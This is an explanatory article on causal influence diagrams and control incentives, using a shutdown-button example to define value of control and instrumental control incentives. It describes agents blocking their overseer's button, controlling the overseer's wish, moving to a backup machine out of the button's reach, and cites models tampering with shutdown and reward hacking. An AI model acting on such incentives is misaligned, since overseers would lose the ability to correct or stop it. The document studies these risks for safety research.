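# When an AI agent gains by controlling its overseer, its objective or its off switch: the causal analysis of control incentives

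## What does a causal influence diagram show about an overseen agent?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent decides, what it can observe when deciding, what counts as success for it, and which other parts of its environment matter. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to study incentives, particularly which variables an agent would gain by controlling.

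Researchers worry most about the variables people use for oversight. People who run an AI system usually keep some means of correcting it, such as a shutdown button, a channel for new commands, or the power to rewrite the reward function (the rule that scores the system's behaviour). An agent may achieve its goal more fully by interfering with these. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, traces the problem to slightly wrong objectives. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they mean by success, and an agent that pursues what they did write down may have reason to ignore a shutdown instruction or to stop anyone from giving it. For example, one agent in the racing game Coast Runners learned to collect power-ups over and over instead of finishing the course. This is harmless in a video game, because the designers notice, stop the agent and fix the score. It is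 more worrying when the agent has some influence over whether they can stop it.

This part of the worry is called the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that Nate Soares and colleagues framed it broadly in 2015, as the challenge of making "corrigible" agents, which cooperate with correction and even repair a broken shutdown button. Thornley later narrowed it to two demands, that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and that it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The second demand is harder to meet. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a short proof that an optimal agent will not switch itself off in any situation where carrying on is worth strictly more to it. This result is hard to get around because it is nearly a tautology, since an agent achieves very little once someone has switched it off.

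When Carey wrote in June 2024, the case for concern still relied on speculation about future systems, and some experts considered it a distraction. The evidence is now more concrete. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns ordinary agent tasks into shutdown tests, cites work from the same year in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task.

Tests like these need a finished system. Causal influence diagrams are meant to reveal risks before anyone trains the agent, as Zac Kenton (2022) explains in *Discovering Agents*. People often make this kind of prediction without knowing how a system works inside. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess player, who has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen whether the player is a person or a program. The prediction is imperfect, and it assumes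 a player "smart enough" to do what helps it win. It also requires knowing the game or task. A pilot has an incentive to reach a safe altitude, for example, but which altitude is safe depends on whether the pilot is flying an aeroplane or a helicopter.

### From advice to prediction

Influence diagrams are much older than their use in analysing AI agents. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the first use to 1973, when analysts wanted to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and work out what the US Defense Intelligence Agency's information was worth. The usual tool, a decision tree, needs a separate branch for every way that events might go, and there were too many possibilities in the Gulf. An influence diagram has one node for each variable instead. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall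 that a single diagram replaced a good deal of awkward work with trees. Their original paper on the method, *Influence Diagrams*, presents the diagram as a description that a computer can process and that people with no technical training can read.

In that tradition, the analyst drew the diagram to find the best decision and recommend it to the decision-maker, who was the client. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the diagram to help people affected by an agent predict its behaviour. The decision-maker is now a machine-learning system or some other optimiser, and the best decision is a forecast of what the system will tend to do.

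The expected utility calculation stays the same under this reversal, but the assumption that the agent optimises matters far more, because a forecast is wrong if the system fails to find the best decision, while good advice is still good if the client ignores it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a November 2026 paper on personal AI agents, cites the reversed use among earlier work on which incentives a system already has.

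### Nodes, arrows and policies

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a rectangle, stands for something the agent chooses. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for a quantity the agent tries to maximise; if there are several, the agent tries to maximise their sum. Chance nodes stand for all other variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first has a direct causal influence on the second. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

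Arrows into a decision node are information links, often dashed, which show what the agent observes when it decides. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve somebody's fitness. The recommendation is the decision and fitness is the utility. The right intake depends on how physically active the person is, but the system cannot measure that and sees only the step count from a fitness tracker. So physical activity has one arrow to fitness and another to the step count, the recommendation has an arrow to fitness, and an information link runs from the step count to the recommendation. There is no link from physical activity to the recommendation, which shows that the system does not observe activity directly.

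The agent chooses a policy, a rule for making its decision given each thing it might observe. The rule may include randomness. Each policy has an expected utility, which is the average total utility over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Several policies can be optimal, so later definitions have to account for ties.

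### The button example

Suppose an agent has a shutdown button and an overseer who may want to use it. W is 1 if the overseer wants to stop the agent and 0 if not, with probability 0.5 each. The agent makes one decision, D, which is whether to block the button or leave it alone. The button goes down (B = 1) only if the overseer wants to stop the agent and the agent has left the button alone. The agent's utility U is 10 if the button stays up and 0 if it goes down, minus c if the agent blocks it. For now, c = 1.

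| | Agent leaves the button | Agent blocks the button |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer wants to stop the agent (probability 0.5) | Button goes down, utility 0 | Button stays up, utility 9 |
| Overseer does not want to (probability 0.5) | Button stays up, utility 10 | Button stays up, utility 9 |
| Expected utility | 5 | 9 |

The agent gets 9 from blocking and 5 from leaving. That difference is its only reason to block; it doesn't dislike the overseer and has no particular attachment to staying switched on.

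The graph has four arrows. W → B and D → B are there because the button's state depends on what the overseer wants and on what the agent has done. B → U is there because the agent scores only while the button is up. D → U represents the utility the agent loses by blocking the button, whether or not the overseer tries to press it.

No arrow enters D, so the agent decides without knowing what the overseer wants, and its policy is a single choice. If the agent could read the overseer's intention first, the diagram would gain an information link W → D, and the agent would have four deterministic policies. Never blocking would still yield 5, and always blocking would still yield 9. Blocking only when the overseer wants to stop the agent would yield 9.5, since the agent would incur the penalty for blocking only half the time. Blocking only when the overseer doesn't want to stop the agent would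 yield 4.5.

None of these numbers appear in the graph. It shows only which variables exist and which influence which, so many different situations share the same graph. If the penalty for blocking were 6 instead of 1, the four arrows would be the same, but blocking would yield only 4 and the agent would do best to leave the button alone. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the graph from a model, which also includes the numbers. A result about the graph holds in every situation with those arrows, not just the one that a particular model describes.

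The kind of model that the later work uses is a structural causal influence model. Carey and colleagues define it as a graph together with three further ingredients. Every node gets its own background variable, which holds whatever randomness affects that node. Every node except the decision gets a function, which computes its value from its parents in the graph and its background variable. And there is a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another. Writing D = 1 for blocking and D = 0 for leaving, the functions in the button example are

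$$W = \varepsilon_W, \qquad B = W(1 - D), \qquad U = 10(1 - B) - cD,$$

where $\varepsilon_W$ is a fair coin with the values 0 and 1. The other background variables do nothing here. The decision has no function, because supplying one is the agent's job. Once the agent has a policy, the gap closes and what remains is an ordinary causal model, of the kind that statisticians use for questions that have nothing to do with agents.

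### Interventions and counterfactuals

Researchers can use such a model to answer questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Carey, following Judea Pearl's work on causality, arranges these three kinds of question in that order, as a ladder.

Two variables are associated when observing one changes the probability of the other. Suppose the agent leaves the button alone and somebody sees it go down. The overseer must have wanted to stop the agent, so the probability that W = 1 rises from 0.5 to 1. If a technician jams the button down instead, its position is no evidence of what the overseer wants, and the probability stays at 0.5.

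The screwdriver is an intervention. In the model, an intervention on B replaces the function for B with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Setting B to 1 this way is written do(B = 1). The value another variable takes as a result is called a potential response and is marked with a subscript, so $U_{B=1}$ is the agent's utility when something forces the button down. Interventions on the decision work the same way. $B_{\text{block}}$ is the state of the button if the agent blocks it, which is always 0, and $B_{\text{leave}}$ is its state if the agent leaves it alone, which equals W.

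A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. For example, if the agent left the button alone, the button went down and the agent scored 0, what would it have scored if it had blocked? Hammond, Everitt and colleagues work through a question of this form in three steps in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. The first step is to update the background variables using the facts. Here the button went down, so the coin must have come up 1. The second is to intervene by setting the decision to "block", and the third is to run the functions forward again with the same coin. The button stays up and the agent scores 9.

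The analysis of control also requires the nested counterfactual, which lets an action have its effect through only one variable. Carey and colleagues introduce it with the example of a lecturer who might put a lecture online. This could affect students' test results both directly and by changing attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can imagine that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture had gone online. The resulting test score is a nested counterfactual because one variable has the value it would have in a different scenario.

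In the button example, imagine that the agent leaves the button alone and pays nothing, but that the button behaves as if the agent had blocked it. The symbol for the resulting utility is $U_{B_{\text{block}}}$. To compute it, take a value of the coin, work out what B would be under blocking, and then find the utility with B held at that value and the actual decision unchanged. More generally, for a decision $d$ and background $\varepsilon$,

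$$U_{B_d}(\varepsilon) = U_{b}(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } b = B_d(\varepsilon).$$

The button stays up whatever the overseer wants, so the agent scores 10. When the agent actually leaves the button alone, it scores 5 on average. Blocking therefore gains the agent 5 through its effect on the button and loses it 1 through the direct arrow from D to U, for a net gain of 4 (from 5 to 9).

If the agent blocks the button and takes the one-point penalty, but the button behaves as if the agent had left it alone, the agent scores −1 when the overseer wants to stop it and 9 otherwise. It averages 4, instead of the 9 it gets when blocking works. Without its effect on the button, blocking only loses the agent a point. The definition of an instrumental control incentive will use this comparison.

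Critics rightly object that experiments cannot always settle counterfactuals of this sort. Suppose a lamp lights on half of all days, whichever way the switch is set. The switch might be disconnected and the lamp unreliable, or a hidden coin might decide each morning which position means "on". Someone who can try only one position a day could never tell which is true. Yet on a day when the lamp stays dark, setting the switch the other way would have lit it only in the second case. Carey acknowledges that no experiment, even in principle, can test the assumptions needed to determine quantities that combine outcomes from two alternative worlds, although it is often possible to bound those quantities. The button example avoids this problem because its functions are stipulated. For a real system, somebody has to supply the functions or find a method that doesn't need them.

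### What a graph can rule out

A graphical test is a rule for answering a question about a decision problem using only the arrows in its diagram, without the functions or probabilities.

A very simple test of whether the agent's decision can change a variable is to look for a chain of arrows, all pointing forwards, from the decision to the variable. The button graph has such a chain from D to B but none from D to W, so the agent's choice cannot change what the overseer wants. This holds in every model with this graph, regardless of how much the agent loses by blocking, how often the overseer wants to stop it, or how clever it is. It does depend on having the right graph. If the agent can talk to the overseer beforehand, the diagram needs an arrow D → W, and the proof no longer holds.

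The conclusion is weaker when the test finds a chain. The arrows D → B → U allow the agent to affect its utility through the button, but they do not guarantee that it can. For example, the same graph fits an overseer who never wants to stop the agent, in which case the button stays up whatever the agent does. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. (Carey and colleagues wrote "is compatible with" in 2020 for the same thing.) Finding that a graph admits an incentive is therefore a reason to look more closely, whereas finding that it does not guarantees that no model with that graph has the incentive.

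A graphical test is sound if it never rules out an incentive that some model with that graph has. It is complete if it rules out an incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. Neither property is enough by itself, since a test that never rules anything out is sound and a test that rules out everything is complete. A test with both properties rules out exactly the incentives that the graph alone can rule out, and a more precise answer requires facts about the particular model.

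Soundness and completeness are proved in different ways, and the chain-of-arrows test is a simple example of both. A soundness proof must cover every model. If no chain leads from the decision to a variable, changing the decision changes neither the variable's inputs nor anything those inputs depend on, so the variable stays the same. A completeness proof needs only one suitable model for each graph that has a chain. In that model, the decision can be 0 or 1 and each later node in the chain copies the one before it, so changing the decision changes the variable at the end. Proofs about actual incentives have the same two parts, but completeness is harder to prove because the model must make the agent gain from something, not merely cause it.

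Even a perfect test of this kind gives only a yes or no answer, without measuring how strong the incentive is. The button graph, for example, is the same whether blocking gains the agent 4 units of utility or 4 million. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list this limitation in *Incentives from a causal perspective* when discussing whether an agent will respond to commands such as an instruction to switch off, and it also applies to control.

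*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives sound and complete tests for four concepts in graphs with a single decision. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain these concepts as questions about the agent. Two concern information, asking what the agent would want to know before it decides and which changes in its environment an optimal agent responds to. The other two concern control. Value of control covers what the agent would like to control, whether or not it can. An instrumental control incentive exists only where the agent both wants control and is able to exert it.

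## When would an agent gain by setting a variable itself?

In the button example, the agent loses a point for blocking the button, so its best score is 9. If it could decide directly how the button works, it would make the button stay up whatever the overseer wanted and score 10 without blocking it. The extra point is the button's value of control.

*Agent Incentives* defines the concept for models with a single decision. Normally the agent chooses only its policy, π. Suppose it may also choose the structural function of some other variable X, replacing the existing function with a new one, $g^X$. Then X has positive value of control if

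$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\, g^X}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}],$$

where U is the agent's total utility. The left side is the best expected utility the agent can get as things stand. The right side is the best it can get by choosing the new function and the policy together. The value of control is the difference between them, and it is never negative, because the agent could always keep the function that X already has.

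The new function can use only X's parents in the graph and X's own background variable. An ordinary intervention such as do(B = 0) is the special case of a constant function. The agent needs only a constant function for the button, B, and for the overseer's wish, W. If W is always 0, nobody tries to stop the agent, so it leaves the button alone and scores 10. B and W therefore each have a value of control of 1.

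The value of control measures how much the agent would gain from extra power, not how much it gains by interfering with the power it already has. If the penalty for blocking is 6, the agent does best to leave the button alone and score 5, so control of the button is worth another 5. If there is no penalty, control is worth nothing, because the agent can already keep the button up by blocking. It will do so every time, so a low value of control does not by itself show that the agent will leave the button alone.

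The definition also assumes a clean intervention, one that affects the rest of the world only through X. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, illustrate this assumption with the monkey's paw story, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through his son's death, so the wish changes more than his wealth. Blocking the button is a milder example, since it keeps the button up but also loses the agent a point.

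### Where the concept comes from

*Agent Incentives* traces value of control to Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which mainly presents an algorithm for finding the best policy directly from a diagram. Matheson, Howard's co-author on the original influence diagram paper, developed the idea in a 1990 chapter on valuing information and control. Shachter and Heckerman describe value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control a variable optimally. Analysts used this number as a sensitivity check, to see how much the best attainable result depended on each part of the model.

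In 2019, Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents. They said an agent has an "intervention incentive" on X if some change in how X depends on its parents would raise the agent's best expected utility. Carey and colleagues noted a year later that this is the same as positive value of control, and *Agent Incentives* went back to the older name. In decision analysis, a variable with high value of control was an opportunity for the client, but the designers of an AI system may need to protect such a variable from the agent.

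### Control that improves information

Controlling B or W helps the agent by keeping the button up. An agent can also gain by controlling a variable that has no effect on the button, if it can learn something from that variable.

Suppose the agent reads a memo, M, about what the overseer wants. This adds two arrows to the graph, W → M and M → D. At first the memo reads 1 ("wants to stop the agent") or 0 at random, regardless of what the overseer wants. The agent can learn nothing from it, so it always blocks and scores 9.

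If the agent could choose the memo's function, it would set M = W to make the memo accurate. The agent would then do as well as if it read the overseer's intention directly, which yields 9.5, so the memo's value of control is 0.5.

Setting the memo to a constant would not help the agent. If the memo always read 0, the agent would always get good news, but the news would be uninformative and the agent would still score 9. Shachter and Heckerman make this point with a company that must choose its inventory before it knows the demand for its product. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" earns the company nothing, but making the forecast accurate can be worth as much as knowing the demand in advance. The definition therefore lets the agent choose a whole function. Because the agent also chooses its policy to fit that function, a memo that always stated the opposite of the truth would be just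 as useful as an accurate one.

A small improvement in the memo's accuracy may not benefit the agent. If the memo is right 80% of the time and reads 0, leaving the button alone yields 8 on average but blocking yields 9, so the agent keeps blocking and ignores the memo. The memo helps only if its accuracy is above 90%. This threshold doesn't affect the definition, which lets the agent choose the best function available, here one with perfect accuracy.

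Now suppose the agent can also see the button's colour, C. The only arrow from C goes to D, and no arrow enters C. The agent could base its decision on the colour, but this would never help, and neither would repainting the button. The agent can't use the colour as a second memo, because C's new function could depend on W only if there were an arrow W → C. There would be one if the button lit up whenever the overseer was about to press it.

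### Observations the agent can ignore

Checking only for directed paths would not rule out value of control for the colour, because the graph contains the path C → D → U. A better test accounts for the agent's ability to ignore the colour. It uses d-separation, a standard rule for determining from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known.

Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and let Z be the set of known variables. Z blocks the path if either of these conditions holds:

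- The path contains a chain (→ K →) or a fork (← K →) whose middle variable K is in Z.
- The path contains a collider (→ K ←), and neither K nor anything downstream of K is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every model with that graph.

The rule for colliders is the least intuitive. In the graph without the memo, we can't infer from the overseer's wish alone whether the agent has blocked the button. But if we know that the overseer wanted to press the button and that it stayed up, we can infer that the agent blocked it. Knowing the state of B, the collider in W → B ← D, connects W and D.

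An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations together d-separate it from every utility downstream of the decision. The colour C meets this condition. Every path from C starts with C → D, and the decision D counts as known, so D blocks any path that continues forwards from it. The only other path, C → D ← M ← W → B → U, goes backwards through the memo M. It is open at D because D is a collider on it, but M blocks it because the agent knows M.

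The memo is different because no variable between M and U on the path M ← W → B → U is known. The memo is therefore requisite even when it is pure noise, because the test uses only the arrows, and W → M is one of them.

Removing the information links from all nonrequisite observations yields the minimal reduction. In this example, C → D is the only arrow to go.

### The graphical test

*Agent Incentives* proves that a graph admits positive value of control for a variable X, other than the decision, if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. The results below are for the button example, with c = 1 and a memo that is initially noise.

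| Variable | The agent's best use of control | Best expected utility (9 without control) | Directed path in the minimal reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, B | Keep it up | 10 | B → U |
| Overseer's wish, W | Make it always 0 | 10 | W → B → U |
| Memo, M | Make it accurate | 9.5 | M → D → U |
| Colour, C | None helps | 9 | None |

The theorem covers a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), by van Merwijk and colleagues, extends the test for useful observations to several decisions, provided the agent never forgets anything that would still help it.

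### Why the test never misses value of control

To prove soundness, we need to show that an agent gains nothing by controlling X in any model whose minimal reduction has no directed path from X to a utility.

The proof relies on the lemma that there is always an optimal policy that ignores every nonrequisite observation. If an optimal policy reacts to the button's colour, we can replace it with one that always does what the original would do on seeing a red button. Given the decision and the other observations, the colour carries no information about utility, so whatever is best when the button is red is also best when it is green. The new policy is therefore optimal too.

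*Agent Incentives* proves in general that an agent can ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once. This needs proof because observations that are useless individually may be useful together. For example, an agent with two accurate memos could discard either one without loss, but would lose half a point if it discarded both. Under d-separation, both memos are requisite because each has its own open path through W.

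With the lemma, the proof takes five steps:

1. Let the agent replace X's function with any $g^X$ it likes. Since $g^X$ respects the graph, the result is another model with the same graph.
2. The lemma applies to this new model too. Some policy $\tilde\pi$ is therefore optimal in it and ignores every nonrequisite observation.
3. Delete the links from those observations. This doesn't affect $\tilde\pi$, which never used them, so its expected utility stays the same.
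4. The graph is now the minimal reduction, in which no directed path leads from X to a utility. Put X's original function back. Utility cannot change, because nothing that feeds into it depends on X.
5. Restore the deleted links. The agent could have followed $\tilde\pi$ in the original model all along, so its best policy there is at least as good.

In symbols,

$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[U_{g^X}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[U] \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U].$$

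This holds for every $g^X$, so the agent gains nothing by controlling X. The proof allows some optimal policies to depend on the colour. An agent might block red and green buttons for different reasons, or break ties by colour, but repainting the button still could not raise its best score.

### Why no better test is possible from the graph alone

Completeness means that for every graph that contains the path, there is some model with positive value of control. *Agent Incentives* builds such a model in each of two cases.

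If the path from X to the utility avoids the decision, the agent can gain by setting X when each later variable on the path copies the one before it, the same setup used for the chain-of-arrows test. X and everything off the path start at 0, so the agent scores 0 whatever it does. Changing X to 1 raises its score to 1.

If the path goes through the decision, X can matter only by changing what the agent observes, so the model has to make that information valuable for choosing an action, not just for predicting utility. For example, if blocking the button lowered the agent's utility by 11 points, the agent could predict its utility exactly from an accurate memo, but it would leave the button alone whatever the memo said.

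In the model, the agent guesses the value of a hidden coin, S, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Its utility is S × D, where D is its guess, so it scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Before guessing, it observes O = X × S. When X is 0, O is always 0, so every policy averages 0. When X is 1, O equals S, so the agent scores 1 by copying O. Control of X is worth 1 because X determines whether the agent can see the coin.

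In more complicated graphs, the path connecting O to the utility may run through several hidden coins, $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_m$, and the agent's score depends on guessing the last. Between each pair of neighbours is a collider whose value the agent can observe. The model sets each collider to the product of its two neighbours, which reveals only whether they match. If the agent can also see $S_0$, it multiplies everything together:

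$$S_0 \times (S_0 S_1) \times (S_1 S_2) \times \cdots \times (S_{m-1} S_m) = S_m.$$

Every coin except the last appears twice and cancels, since its square is 1. Without $S_0$, the agent knows which coins match but not which way up any of them is, so its guess about $S_m$ is no better than chance.

These models are artificial, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can overestimate incentives. They suggest adapting a theorem by Christopher Meek, which implies that if a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, they do so for almost all choices of probabilities. Expecting a similar result for incentives seems too hopeful when control works through information. In the button example, the memo has no value of control in a whole range of models, since this holds for any penalty above 10.

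### What the test added

According to Carey, the only sound test for value of control known before this work was Shachter's rule that X must be an ancestor of a utility (the full graph must have a directed path from X to a utility). That rule cannot rule out the button's colour, because it counts the path C → D → U. The newer test removes C → D before checking for a directed path.

It can also rule out observations that are informative but redundant. Everitt and colleagues extend their fitness example so that the system sees both a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from it. The estimate carries no information about physical activity that the step count lacks, so the system gains nothing by improving the estimate. It could gain from updating the tracker's firmware, because that might make the step count more accurate.

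The improvement is fairly narrow, because the two tests disagree only about variables for which every path to a utility includes a nonrequisite link. They agree on the original four-arrow button graph, where the agent observes nothing, and on a content recommender that *Agent Incentives* analyses, where all the observations are requisite. Every variable in the recommender's graph except its decision admits positive value of control. The proof of completeness matters more than the extra cases, because it shows that ruling out more variables requires knowing more than the graph.

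### Telling the two reasons apart

The path from X to the utility also indicates why the agent might gain. Everitt and colleagues classify the incentive as one for control of the outcome if the path avoids the decision, as B → U does. They classify it as one for better information if the path enters the decision through an observation that would still be useful with all its outgoing arrows removed. The memo is such an observation because the arrow from W makes it useful. At least one of these reasons applies to every variable with an intervention incentive, and both apply to some. For example, the overseer's wish affects the button directly and also affects what the agent learns from the memo.

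The distinction helps in choosing a safeguard, since protecting the button does not protect the memo. But the term "control of the outcome" can be misleading. Carey gives the example of a player who guesses the result of a fair coin toss without seeing it, scoring 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The player's best expected score is 0.5. A player who controlled the coin could make it always land heads and score 1, so the value of control is 0.5. This counts as control of the outcome because the coin affects the score along a path that does not pass through the guess, yet the player has no preference for heads over tails. The player gains only because the coin becomes predictable. An agent that has to anticipate what a person will do could likewise gain from controlling that person, without caring which choice the person makes.

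### Variables the agent cannot affect

In the button example, W, which represents what the overseer wants, has as much value of control as the button, although the agent cannot affect W. Carey and colleagues criticise the intervention incentive for including such variables. They point out that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive for its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. They conclude that the concept overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn and would benefit from controlling the weather.

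The extra results can still be useful if the diagram might be missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues note that players of Super Mario World have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code. A designer drawing the game's diagram would probably have left out an arrow from the player's moves to the code that keeps score. Value of control would still identify the score as worth protecting, because the criterion doesn't depend on that arrow.

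If the diagram is right, however, we can't infer from W's value of control what the agent will do to the overseer. An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent be able to affect the variable, so there can be one for the button but not for the overseer's wish.

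## When does an agent gain through a variable it can influence?

Value of control covers even things an agent cannot bring about, such as a chess opponent's immediate resignation. Carey and colleagues therefore proposed a concept in 2020 that is limited to what an agent can achieve with the decisions it has.

They explain this with the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. If the lecturer could set any variable by magic, it would help to control anything that affects the students' test results, including whether students fall ill. In reality, the lecturer cannot keep students healthy but can change attendance by putting the lecture online. Attendance affects test results, so it is both useful and possible to control.

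Carey and colleagues called this a control incentive. A year later, *Agent Incentives* renamed it an instrumental control incentive, or ICI, because controlling the variable is a means of gaining utility.

### The definition

Take a model with one decision D, total utility U and some other variable X. In *Agent Incentives*, there is an ICI on X in the decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

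$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

The decision context is what the agent has observed when it decides, which is the values of D's parents. In the four-arrow button graph, the agent observes nothing, so there is only one context and the condition can be dropped. The right-hand side is then the expected utility of an optimal policy.

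On the left-hand side, d is some decision the agent could have made, and $X_d$ is the value X would have taken under that decision. The nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$ is the agent's utility if X took that value while the agent still did what $\pi^*$ prescribes. The new value of X affects everything downstream of X, but the decision's other effects stay as they were. If the two sides differ, the agent's utility depends on the effect its decision has on X.

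In the button example with c = 1, blocking is the only optimal policy. Its expected utility is 9, but this would fall to 4 if the agent blocked and the button still behaved as if left alone. There is therefore an ICI on the button, B. The agent's decision does not affect the overseer's wish, W, so W would be the same if the agent left the button alone, and the expected utility stays at 9. There is therefore no ICI on W, although its value of control is 1.

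The definition uses "≠" instead of "<" because the difference can go either way. If the penalty for blocking is 6, the agent does best to leave the button alone and score 5. If the button then behaved as if the agent had blocked it, the agent would score 10. Carey and colleagues allow for both the case where the agent could gain by controlling X and the case where it would lose something if it no longer could. An ICI therefore doesn't prove that an agent will interfere, since the agent in this example has one and still leaves the button alone.

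Once the agent observes something, whether there is an ICI can depend on the context. Suppose c = 1 again, and the agent reads the overseer's intention before deciding, so that it blocks only when the overseer wants to stop it. When the overseer does want to stop it, the agent scores 9, and it would score −1 if the button behaved as if left alone. When the overseer does not, the agent leaves the button alone and scores 10, and the button would have stayed up under either decision. So there is an ICI on the button in the first context but not in the second. A graph admits an ICI on a variable if some model with that graph has one in at least one context.

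### The wordings of 2020 and 2021

The 2020 definition requires that, for every optimal policy, there is a context with positive probability and an alternative decision d for which the two sides differ. The context can therefore depend on the policy, whereas in *Agent Incentives* a single context must work for every optimal policy. The definition in *Agent Incentives* also does not specify whether the inequality must hold for some d or for every d.

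Moving the context makes no difference. An agent chooses separately for each context it might observe, so combining optimal choices from different contexts still gives an optimal policy. Suppose every context had an optimal choice under which the agent's effect on X didn't matter. A policy made up of those choices would be optimal, and the effect wouldn't matter in any context, so there would be no incentive under the 2020 definition either.

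The inequality needs to hold for only one d. If it had to hold for every d, no variable in any model would have an ICI, because there is always an optimal policy that makes a definite decision in each context. When d is the decision that policy makes, $X_d$ is just X and the two sides are equal. The proof in *Agent Incentives* also needs only one suitable d.

Whether the same d has to work for every optimal policy matters only when there are ties. The button example has one at c = 5, where leaving the button alone and blocking it both yield 5. The d that makes a difference is blocking for an agent that leaves the button alone (10 instead of 5), and leaving it alone for an agent that blocks (0 instead of 5). The 2020 wording allows each policy its own d, so there is an ICI on the button. If one d had to work for every optimal policy, there would be none, because no single d makes a difference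 for both agents.

The 2020 wording seems better here. Both agents' utilities depend on how their decisions affect the button, and it would be odd for the incentive to vanish at exactly one value of the penalty. The graphical test is the same for either wording.

### Two copies of the decision

Everitt, Fox and colleagues make the nested counterfactual easier to picture by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other has all of the decision's remaining effects. There is an ICI on X if the first copy influences the agent's utility.

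In the button example, one copy determines how the button behaves and the other determines whether the agent pays the penalty. With c = 1, the expected utilities are:

| | Button behaves as if left alone | Button behaves as if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays nothing | 5 | 10 |
| Agent pays for blocking | 4 | 9 |

A real agent has only one decision, so it can reach only the 5 and the 9, where the copies agree. The other two numbers are nested counterfactuals. The check for an ICI starts from the agent's best real option, 9, and changes only the copy that acts through the button, which gives 4.

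This differs from giving the agent full control of the button, which would bring back value of control. The first copy can only make the button behave as it would have if the agent had blocked it or left it alone. If the agent could only loosen the button, so that it failed half the time, the copy could loosen it too but couldn't disable it.

### The link to mediation analysis

Statisticians had studied the same quantity long before anyone applied it to AI agents. They use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Statins, for example, may reduce heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol and partly in other ways. In the button example, the decision is the treatment, the button is the mediator and utility is the outcome.

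*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets out Judea Pearl's definitions of these effects. Let $x^*$ be the treatment someone actually receives, x an alternative, Z the mediator and Y the outcome. The natural indirect effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}],$$

the change in the outcome when the treatment stays the same but the mediator becomes what it would have been under the alternative. If the agent's decision takes the place of the treatment, this is the left-hand side of the ICI definition minus the right-hand side. Carey and colleagues accordingly describe their incentive as a nonzero natural indirect effect on utility through X, which has to be present under every optimal policy.

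The idea goes back to James Robins and Sander Greenland, who used other names for these effects in 1992. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Pearl chose "natural" because the mediator may vary as it naturally would, instead of being held at one value for everybody. The definition of the ICI likewise lets the button respond to the overseer as it would have under the other decision, rather than fixing it up or down.

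For the agent that blocks at c = 1, the natural indirect effect of switching to "leave" is 4 − 9 = −5. The natural direct effect is 10 − 9 = 1, the gain from no longer incurring c while the button still behaves as if blocked. The two effects sum to −4, the full difference between blocking and leaving.

The direct and indirect effects do not always sum to the total effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, defines the indirect effect with the treatment already switched to its new value, because the two effects then always sum to the total. Pearl's formula and the ICI both use the version with the treatment held at its old value, which does not guarantee this.

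The choice of starting decision can determine whether there is an incentive at all. Suppose that instead of blocking the button, the agent can move to a backup machine that the button doesn't reach. There it scores 9 regardless of the button, and the overseer, seeing an empty machine, leaves the button up. The graph has the same four arrows as before. The agent does best to move, since staying yields 5. If the button behaved as if the agent had stayed, the agent would still score 9, so there is no ICI on the button. For an agent that stayed, the same change to the button would be worth 5 points. The ICI starts from the optimal decision, which seems right here because the agent moves to get out of the button's reach and gains nothing by keeping the button up.

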